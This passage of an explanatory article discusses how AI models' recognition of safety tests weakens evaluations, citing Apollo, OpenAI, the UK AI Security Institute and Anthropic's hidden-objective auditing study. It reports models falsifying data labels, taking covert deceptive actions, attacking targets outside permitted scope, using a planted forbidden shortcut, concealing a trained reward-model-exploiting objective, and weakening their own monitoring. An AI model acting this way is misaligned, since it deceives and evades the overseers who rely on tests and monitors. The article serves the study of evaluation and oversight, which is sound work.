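It could still depend on Astra recognizing the test without saying so. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulation was good but left some clues. Astra had a harder task because it saw only one record at a time, but it is also the more capable model and may have noticed clues that GPT-5.6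 Sol missed.

A short calculation shows why unspoken recognition matters so much. Let *r* be the misbehaviour rate in a test and *a* the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If recognition prevents all misbehaviour, the rate in the remaining runs is

*r* / (1 − *a*).

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it had recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and falsified nothing in them, the rate in the others would be 0.34%, still far below the 36% that Apollo found for GPT-5.6 Sol in 100 runs. But Apollo's figures for verbalised awareness can't rule out that Astra silently recognised 99% of the runs, in which case the rate in the others would be 17%.

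### How outside evaluators responded

In its 2025 work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Apollo wrote that a model's recognition of a test "reduces the trust we can have in our evaluations". That September, it published research with OpenAI on *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. The researchers found these in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and trained two of OpenAI's models to avoid them. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in one and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded these results.

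Apollo gave a similar warning about Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic said that the model's recognition of tests did not undermine its conclusion that the model was safe, but took the finding as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

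Apollo was more doubtful about Claude Opus 4.6, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, and could not produce meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. The critique objects that Anthropic's report mentions this only as a procedural footnote. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" in preliminary testing. A reader who knows how often the model recognised the tests has much less reason to be reassured by that statement than one who sees it alone.

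According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's position was that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the model recognised tests so often and Apollo had little time. Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them, so its doubts weren't all due to evaluation awareness.

The phrase "or misalignment" shows that Apollo was losing trust in the test rather than in the model. If a test provides almost no evidence, a reader's opinion of the model should return to what it was before the test. A reader who thinks worse of Astra merely because it recognised a test is drawing a conclusion that Apollo did not.

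When a model recognizes that it is being tested, bad results can also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules left internet access unclear and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the results are "notably weaker evidence that Astra would take these actions in real-world scenarios". But a model can also do damage by mistaking a real environment for a test. The institute added that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping.

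Independent commentators have raised the same doubts about OpenAI's most striking result, which comes from a test that gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, lists evaluation awareness among its reasons for doubting this evidence. OpenAI found a lot of metagaming in the test, but reports that Astra's was mostly about whether the problem was impossible on purpose. A model can suspect that without having noticed the trap, so the result may deserve more weight than the raw metagaming rate suggests.

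These are all professional judgements that evaluators and commentators chose to publish. None comes from a randomised comparison, so they can't show how much the disclosure alone changed anyone's trust. To measure that, researchers could give experts the same safety results, include the awareness figures in a random half of the reports, and ask each expert how confident they are that the model would behave well in use.

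The effect on decisions is even less clear. OpenAI released Astra the same day it published the card containing Apollo's reservations. Six days later, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. Readers who formed their opinion on the first day may never have seen the addition.

### Looking for a hidden objective

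If a model's behaviour under observation is weak evidence, evaluators can look for the causes of that behaviour instead. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether researchers could find an aim that a model had learned to conceal.

The researchers started with *reward models*, AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during its training. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it never to admit having this objective.

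Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. After exploring freely, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data as well as the model found the objective, but the fourth, which had no training data, did not.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It found the documents about reward models using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into units that people can more easily interpret. The researchers later found those documents just as well with an ordinary search of the training data for text about worrying AI behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did better on a harder question, which was why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for the recipe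 would find only more recipes, but the units active while the model wrote it included some about reward models' errors. The researchers switched those units on and off and confirmed that the units were causing the model to add the chocolate.

This is encouraging, because a model that behaves well for its examiners can't easily hide what is in its training data. But the exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. The documents that explained the behaviour were a small, identifiable part of the data, and the researchers warn that this may not be true of real models. The teams also knew something was wrong. None of them examined a model with no hidden objective, so the exercise does not show how often auditors would raise a false alarm. Because only four teams took part, the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from who won.

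The fourth team's failure is still a reason to ask what outside evaluators can see. In a card, "external testing" may mean a few days of questioning or a full search of the training data, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone. Apollo had to judge Astra mainly by its behaviour and its written reasoning, the two kinds of evidence that evaluation awareness weakens most. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain signs of misbehaviour.

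METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6. In the report, Anthropic claims that simulated scenarios, interpretability research, monitoring of early use and external tests revealed no dangerous hidden goals. It also claims that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. The first claim is reassuring only if the second is true, so readers gain most from checking the evidence for the second.

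Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* describes it as a key part of how OpenAI reassures lawmakers and the public. But laboratories have reported agents weakening their own monitoring, so a company that tells people it monitors a system also needs to give evidence that the monitoring works. A useful figure would be the share of planted violations that the monitor catches, measured again for each new model.
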